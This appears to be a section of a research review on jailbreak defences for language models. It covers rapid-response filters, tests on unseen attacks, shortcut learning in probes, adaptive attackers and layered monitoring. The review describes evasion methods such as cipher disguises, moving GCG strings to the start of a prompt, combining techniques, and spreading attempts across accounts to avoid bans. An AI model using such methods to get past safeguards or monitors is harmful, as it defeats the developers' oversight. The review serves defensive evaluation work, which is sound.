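After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned filter cut attack success by 99.6% on the observed versions and 93.6% on the shifted variants. About one in 240 previously successful attacks still worked in the first group, and about one in 15 in the second.

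Peng and colleagues tried four other ways of using the examples. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks. The patterns worked well on the observed versions, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example, but lost much more of their effect on the shifted variants. One would expect this because a pattern matches particular wording, which the variants change.

With the fine-tuned filter, the average attack success rate across both groups fell from 12% without generated variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, although the improvement wasn't consistent from one model to the next.

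These are impressive results for a repair, but every shifted variant came from a strategy that the filter had already seen. For example, the filter hadn't seen Morse code before, but it had seen other ciphers. The headline figure also averages over all six strategies, so it doesn't show how well the filter handled Morse code.

The test on harmless prompts was easier still. The researchers took these prompts from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples, and they acknowledge that this probably helped the filter. Few of the prompts are likely to be in cipher, so a filter that blocked every cipher could still do well.

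Developers have since adopted the general approach. In a risk report, Anthropic lists rapid response among its protections, alongside bug bounties and offline monitoring. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme but doesn't explain how reports lead to repairs. It also tested Astra with systematic variations that resemble the variants in *Rapid Response*, but it used them to check its defences before release.

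The Fable 5 repair was a harder test than the benchmark because it involved a system with real users. Anthropic responded to the report and returned the model to service in less than three weeks. But it accepted more false alarms, whereas Peng and colleagues set their filter to keep refusals steady.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Rapid response can't begin until somebody notices the attack. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise harmful answers afterwards, even if it couldn't while the model was writing them. This is plausible when a slower classifier or a person can read the answer, but less so if the answer is also disguised.

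Suppose the developer checks a share r of conversations and recognises a successful jailbreak with probability d when it checks one. The jailbreak will then succeed an average of

1 / (r × d)

times before the developer notices it, counting the time that it does. If the developer checks 5% of conversations and recognises 40% of the successful jailbreaks among them, the average is 50. An attacker who needs only ten successful answers has about an 82% chance of getting them all without being noticed.

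The formula assumes that each success has the same independent chance of discovery. But a classifier that can't read a particular cipher may miss every conversation that uses it, no matter how many are checked.

A fast repair may also help little if the developer is slow to discover the jailbreak. If attackers succeed with a jailbreak 100 times a day, and the developer takes 60 days to notice it and ten more to repair it, the attackers succeed 7,000 times. Repairing it in one day would reduce this only to 6,100, whereas noticing it after ten days would reduce it to 2,000.

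Peng and colleagues therefore think the method suits harms that require a long series of successful exchanges. OpenAI similarly assumes that an attacker building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help across several steps. Each request gives the company another chance to notice the attack. If a single answer can do serious damage, such as a working exploit for widely used software, the repair may come too late.

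The method also works better if the people who find jailbreaks first are willing to report them and use techniques much like those of criminals. A bounty can encourage reports, but it can't ensure that the techniques match. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how a developer generates its variants may be able to design attacks that exploit the repair process.

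## How defences fare against attacks that were not in the suite

Researchers often report that a defence works against "unseen" attacks, but they use the word for at least five different tests. Suppose a developer has trained a model on requests in the form of stories, such as the novel with the letter to a bank's customers. A test attack can then be new in any of these ways:

- New request, known disguise: the attacker asks for another novel, this time about a different crime.
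- Stronger version of a known attack: the attacker uses the same method with more effort, for example by letting a search program run for longer.
- New source of prompts: other people collected the attacks, which differ in subject, layout and style even where the tricks are similar.
- New family or combination: the attacker uses a cipher instead of a story, or puts a story and a cipher together.
- Adaptive attacker: the attacker sees how this particular defence responds and changes tactics until something works.

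The list runs roughly from smaller changes to larger ones. A filter can handle requests disguised in an unfamiliar way and still fail on undisguised requests from an unfamiliar source.

### New requests in a known disguise

Defences usually work against new harmful requests disguised by the same process as those in the suite. The model trained on all four types of WildJailbreak data, for example, answered only 1.7% of such requests.

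Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, used a deliberately trivial rule to study why defences fail. They split a defence into a definition of bad output, given as written rules or labelled examples, and a way to enforce it. When a model gives a harmful answer, the definition may have missed that kind of answer, or the training may have failed to prevent an answer that the definition clearly covers. Ordinary jailbreak tests do not distinguish between these two causes.

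One test defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". Because it is always clear whether an output breaks this rule, every failure comes from how the defence enforces it.

The researchers collected 3,552 questions likely to draw the word "purple" and kept 285 for testing. Three models with seven billion parameters each avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without. After that, all three avoided it on every test question. One model, when asked what red and blue make, described a colour between the two.

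These models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time when the questions included optimised strings found by the search program GCG. The researchers therefore added ten of the strings to half the training questions and trained the models again. The models then avoided the word 100% of the time when tested against ten new GCG strings.

GCG produced the new strings by attacking the models as they were before this last round of training, so the test shows only that the models had learned to resist those strings and similar ones. Many papers would still call this robustness to unseen attacks.

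### Longer searches and moved strings

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how far such gains extend as the attack gradually changes. They mostly used classifiers, which decide, for instance, whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. An attack succeeds if it makes the classifier mislabel an example it had labelled correctly. This is easier to score than a chatbot's answer, and it let the researchers compare models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters.

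Each round of adversarial training ran GCG against the current model and added 200 new examples to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. The GCG searches grew from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%.

The researchers then changed the attack in several ways:

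- They doubled the search to 128 steps. Models of every size kept their gains.
- They switched to BEAST, a weaker search method that also adds a string at the end. Models of every size again benefited, and larger ones had no advantage.
- They trained models on random strings and tested them with GCG. The success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained less.
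- They moved the string from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
- They moved the string to the beginning. No model reliably resisted it.

The first result fits Fu and colleagues' finding that training on short strings helps against longer ones. The last result is more worrying for a developer who relies on a suite. The program and the kind of string stayed the same and only the position changed, yet most of the protection disappeared. Switching from a story to a cipher seems a much larger change. However, these experiments mainly tested classifiers on meaningless strings, and a chatbot may learn something more general from readable disguises.

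Model size alone was an unreliable defence. Before adversarial training, on film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was more vulnerable than another about a fiftieth of its size. Adversarial training made size more useful because larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, though they used more computation.

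### New sources of prompts

A filter can fail on attacks much like those it was trained on just because someone else collected them. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 public datasets of about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, but also many prompt injections. The main filter was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

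Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, evaluated the probe with ordinary cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out testing. In ordinary cross-validation, the tester mixes all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester leaves out each dataset in turn, trains on the others and tests on the one left out.

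The probe's AUC (also called AUROC) fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

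The lower figure pools scores from separately trained probes whose scales may differ, which could account for part of the drop. But accuracy also fell within individual datasets. It dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixture of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. On a collection of ordinary business emails from the energy company Enron, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the probe wrongly flagged about one email in six. On another dataset, it fell by only 1.2 points. The two figures in each comparison come from somewhat different samples of the dataset, but that seems unlikely to explain the larger drops.

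The probe also did poorly on a sample from WildJailbreak when no WildJailbreak prompts were in its training data. It classified 78.6% correctly, but 90.5% of the sample was malicious, so flagging every prompt would have scored better.

### Why familiar sources are easier

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so if the probe can identify a prompt's source, it can often assign the right label without detecting any attack. For instance, an email layout may indicate the Enron collection and therefore the label "harmless". This shortcut works in cross-validation because the training data includes other Enron emails. It doesn't help with datasets absent from the training data, and an attacker could exploit it by formatting an attack as an email.

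To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A classifier gives feature j a weight w_j when it trains on all the datasets and a weight w_j^(−i) when dataset i is missing. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j ).

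If removing one dataset cuts a feature's weight from 2 to 0.06, the retention is at most 0.03, and the feature's usefulness depended almost entirely on that dataset. A negative value means the feature switched to indicating the opposite label.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 (44%) on the larger Gemma-3-27B. Other cut-offs gave shares from 14% to 56%. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the features with 96.6% accuracy, so they held plenty of information that could serve as a shortcut.

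These features may not explain the whole gap. Deleting the 14 on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated for the loss, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, changing overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst result. The probe apparently used some of the same information to recognise attacks, so a developer can't simply delete everything that reveals a prompt's source.

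### A harder split between sources

Majhi and colleagues trained classifiers on four sources of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. They reported F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall R (the share of attacks that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For five simple classifiers that mainly count words or short strings of characters, F1 fell from about 0.96 on familiar sources to between 0.11 and 0.42 on new ones. Two fine-tuned transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, fell to 0.65 and 0.80. But the new test had 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. The share of attacks caught is easier to interpret:

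| Classifier | Attacks caught, familiar sources | Attacks caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Five simple classifiers | 94–96% | 6–27% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (transformer) | 96% | 48% |
| Gemma-2B (transformer) | 97% | 67% |
| Mamba-130M (another kind of neural network) | 96% | 98% |

Mamba looks like an exception, and the researchers credit it with recognising the intent behind an attack. But its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. The researchers describe using a single trained version of Mamba in all their tests, so its training data may have included prompts from the supposedly new sources.

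The training sources contained many jailbreak templates, while the new sources were mostly plain requests. The simple classifiers had probably learned what a jailbreak looks like without learning what makes a request harmful.

### New families and combinations

Before holding out a family of attacks, researchers have to decide which attacks belong to it. *Guarding the Guardrails* separates claims of special privileges, such as an administrator mode, from personas, though another scheme could easily group them together. Testing a persona-trained model on privilege claims would therefore count as a test on a new family only under the first scheme. The same taxonomy puts paraphrases and encodings in one obfuscation family, so a developer could train a filter on paraphrases alone and claim to have covered the whole family, including ciphers.

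Fomin also removed whole categories of attack from the training data. For jailbreaks, accuracy fell only from 70.8% with one dataset held out to 69.8% with the whole category held out, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset. But the category had only two datasets, and mixed collections containing jailbreaks seem to have stayed in the training data. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category are very similar, so when only one was removed, the probe could still learn from good examples in the other.

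Majhi and colleagues tested a new disguise more directly by taking prompts from familiar sources, replacing some letters with digits or symbols, misspelling some words and inserting invisible characters. Under their protocol, most of the classifiers had trained only on clean text. The simple classifiers did best this time. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.95, close to its score on clean prompts, while the two transformers fell from about 0.97 to below 0.69.

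The transformers also failed in different ways. Gemma caught only 56% of the disguised attacks. DeBERTa caught 86%, but it flagged prompts almost at random, since 57% of the prompts it flagged were attacks and attacks made up 55% of the whole test.

The simple classifiers handled new spelling best, although they failed badly on new sources. This may be because the altered spelling left many words and the overall shape of each prompt intact. A full cipher would leave much less for them to recognise.

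Other defences also had uneven results. Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked most jailbreak attempts that used disguises they had not been trained on, whereas the detectors in *Beyond AUROC* missed almost all attacks from some published families. MixAT and the filter in *Rapid Response* also did well, but their tests provide little evidence of how these defences handle unfamiliar kinds of obfuscation.

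Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in 2024 that simple rewording often got harmful requests past the refusal training of leading models. Shida and colleagues found that one technique alone succeeded against gpt-oss-20b in one of seven harm categories (14.3%), while combined techniques succeeded in five (71.4%).

### When the attacker adapts

The tests so far used attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Kim and colleagues then ran GCG again, this time against the models that had resisted all its earlier strings. The share of questions on which the models avoided the word "purple" fell from 100% to 8.7%, 7.7% and 0%.

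The defences failed because training did not enforce the definition of bad output, which was already perfect. However, the attackers had full access to the models, unlike users of a chat window.

One defence that did hold was a program that rejects any output containing the forbidden word, whatever the prompt was. Developers have no equally exact test for harmful advice, so a real output filter will make mistakes wherever its definition of harm is wrong. An attacker can also ask for the answer in a disguised form that the filter doesn't recognise. Even so, the experiment supports checking outputs as well as training the model, since developers can build a filter without anticipating every prompt.

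In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. They report that the attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

### The argument against fixed attack sets

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conclude that training or testing on a fixed set of attacks doesn't produce robustness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

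1. Public attack sets are small, so a defence can easily fit their peculiarities instead of learning something general.
2. In most uses of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still partly useful, because many future cases will be familiar. An attacker, however, deliberately looks for the unfamiliar ones.
3. There is no limit to the ways of writing an attack, so real attacks will differ from those in the set.
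4. A low success rate on the set therefore gives a false sense of security.

Image classifiers gained little protection from training on attacks prepared in advance. Generating new attacks against each classifier during training made them meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack generated.

As an argument about testing, this is convincing. In the purple experiment, a defence scored perfectly on new strings but failed almost completely against a fresh search. Nasr and colleagues add that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that it can at most show that a serious attempt failed to break it.

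The conclusion about training is less certain because only two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks. Both of those also failed. Most of the others target prompt injection, where a malicious instruction can look ordinary.

Activation consistency training is also a partial counterexample. Using a small fixed set of pairs, it protected several models well against attackers trained on each of them. But the attackers' style resembled the examples in that set, so the result doesn't contradict the third step of the argument, which concerns attacks unlike the examples.

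OpenAI's adaptive tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion, but they are harder to evaluate because OpenAI ran them itself and published few details.

### Does it help to raise the attacker's costs?

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have ample computing power, and they ask whether a defence can be broken rather than how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That is a sensible standard for a claim that no attacker can succeed. A developer also wants to know how many attackers will succeed, which depends partly on how hard the defence is to break.

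If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, an attacker spends an average of c / p per success. Cutting p from 50% to 0.5% raises the average number of attempts from 2 to 200. Somebody typing prompts by hand may well give up, but somebody running a program that makes each attempt for a fraction of a penny won't.

In the purple experiment, defences made an attack require more computation. Against one model, GCG originally needed a string of 20 tokens and 100 steps. After fine-tuning and adversarial training, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. Each step also takes longer with a longer string, but a university research group could still run the search.

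Howe and colleagues studied the same question across many models. For a model of a given size, let D be the computation that the developer spends on adversarial training and A the computation that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. They found approximately

A ∝ D^k, with k < 1.

If the exponent k were 0.5, doubling the developer's spending would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%. The attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides double their spending. The exponent was lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training, which favours the attacker further.

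Developers have two reasons to be less pessimistic. Larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this continues. The formula also compares how fast each side's compute grows rather than the totals. The developer trains the model once, whereas the attacker's figure covers a single input, so thousands of separate attacks could still take more compute than the defence.

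That last advantage disappears if a jailbreak can be reused. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and 10,000 people then copy it, the search averages six minutes per person. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore deters attackers much more when each one works for only one task, or when the developer can repair it before many people have used it.

Stopping people who copy published jailbreaks is worthwhile in itself, and a fixed suite is appropriate for that purpose. Nasr and colleagues similarly concede that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

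### Do layers help?

Another reply is that companies rarely rely on one defence. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get through both when their mistakes are independent, and 10% when they miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that both layers miss, so the 1% figure is too optimistic.

Nasr and colleagues mainly tested each defence separately, but also report that adding more detectors didn't solve the problem. Many of the detectors they tested were built the same way, by fine-tuning a small language model on known attacks and harmless prompts, so they probably missed similar attacks.

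The order of the layers also matters. In the two-stage system that Majhi and colleagues built, most attacks from new sources never reached the neural network, so adding it raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573. The network could have caught far more attacks if they had reached it, but it would also have raised many false alarms.

Defences do better against new attacks when they combine layers that work differently from one another. Red-teamers found only one high-risk jailbreak against Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier. Because they could adapt their attacks, this result is more relevant to new attacks than a score on a fixed list.

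Monitoring can also limit the number of attempts, which no filter does by itself. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

Without bans, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. Bans lower that chance, but using ten accounts raises it again to about 62%. Attackers can also practise on an open model that nobody monitors, then use what they have learned on the monitored one. Layered defences can make a persistent attacker's task much harder, but the developer has to test the whole system against people who know how it works, and report the hours, queries and accounts they used.

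### The main results by type of test

In the table, "caught" refers to filters and "success" to attacks on models.

| What was new | Study | What the researchers held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Kim and colleagues | 285 questions | Models avoided the banned word 100% of the time, up from 11–15% |
| Strings of a known type | Kim and colleagues | Ten strings from the same search program | Models avoided the word 100% of the time |
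| Strength of the attack | Howe and colleagues | A search twice as long | Models of every size kept their gains |
| Position of the string | Howe and colleagues | Strings near the end or at the start of the prompt | Larger models mostly resisted strings near the end; none reliably resisted those at the start |
| Source | Fomin | Each dataset in turn | AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B |
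| Source | Majhi and colleagues | Five of nine sources | Simple classifiers caught 6–27% of attacks, transformers 48–67% |
| Disguise | Majhi and colleagues | Altered spelling and invisible characters | F1 of 0.95 for LightGBM, below 0.69 for both transformers |
| Attack method | MixAT | Five methods | On Llama-3-8B, 22.5% success for GCG and at most 2.5% for each of the others |
| Combination | Shida and colleagues | Nothing deliberately; they tested combinations on a released model | Success rose from 14.3% to 71.4% |
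| Adaptive attacker | Kim and colleagues | A new search against the retrained models | Models avoided the word 0–8.7% of the time |
| Adaptive attacker | Nasr and colleagues | Attacks adapted to each of 12 defences | Above 90% success against most |
| Adaptive attacker | Activation consistency training | An attacker trained against each defended model | Success fell from 94% to 1% on gpt-oss-20b and from 88% to 33% on Gemma-4-E4B |
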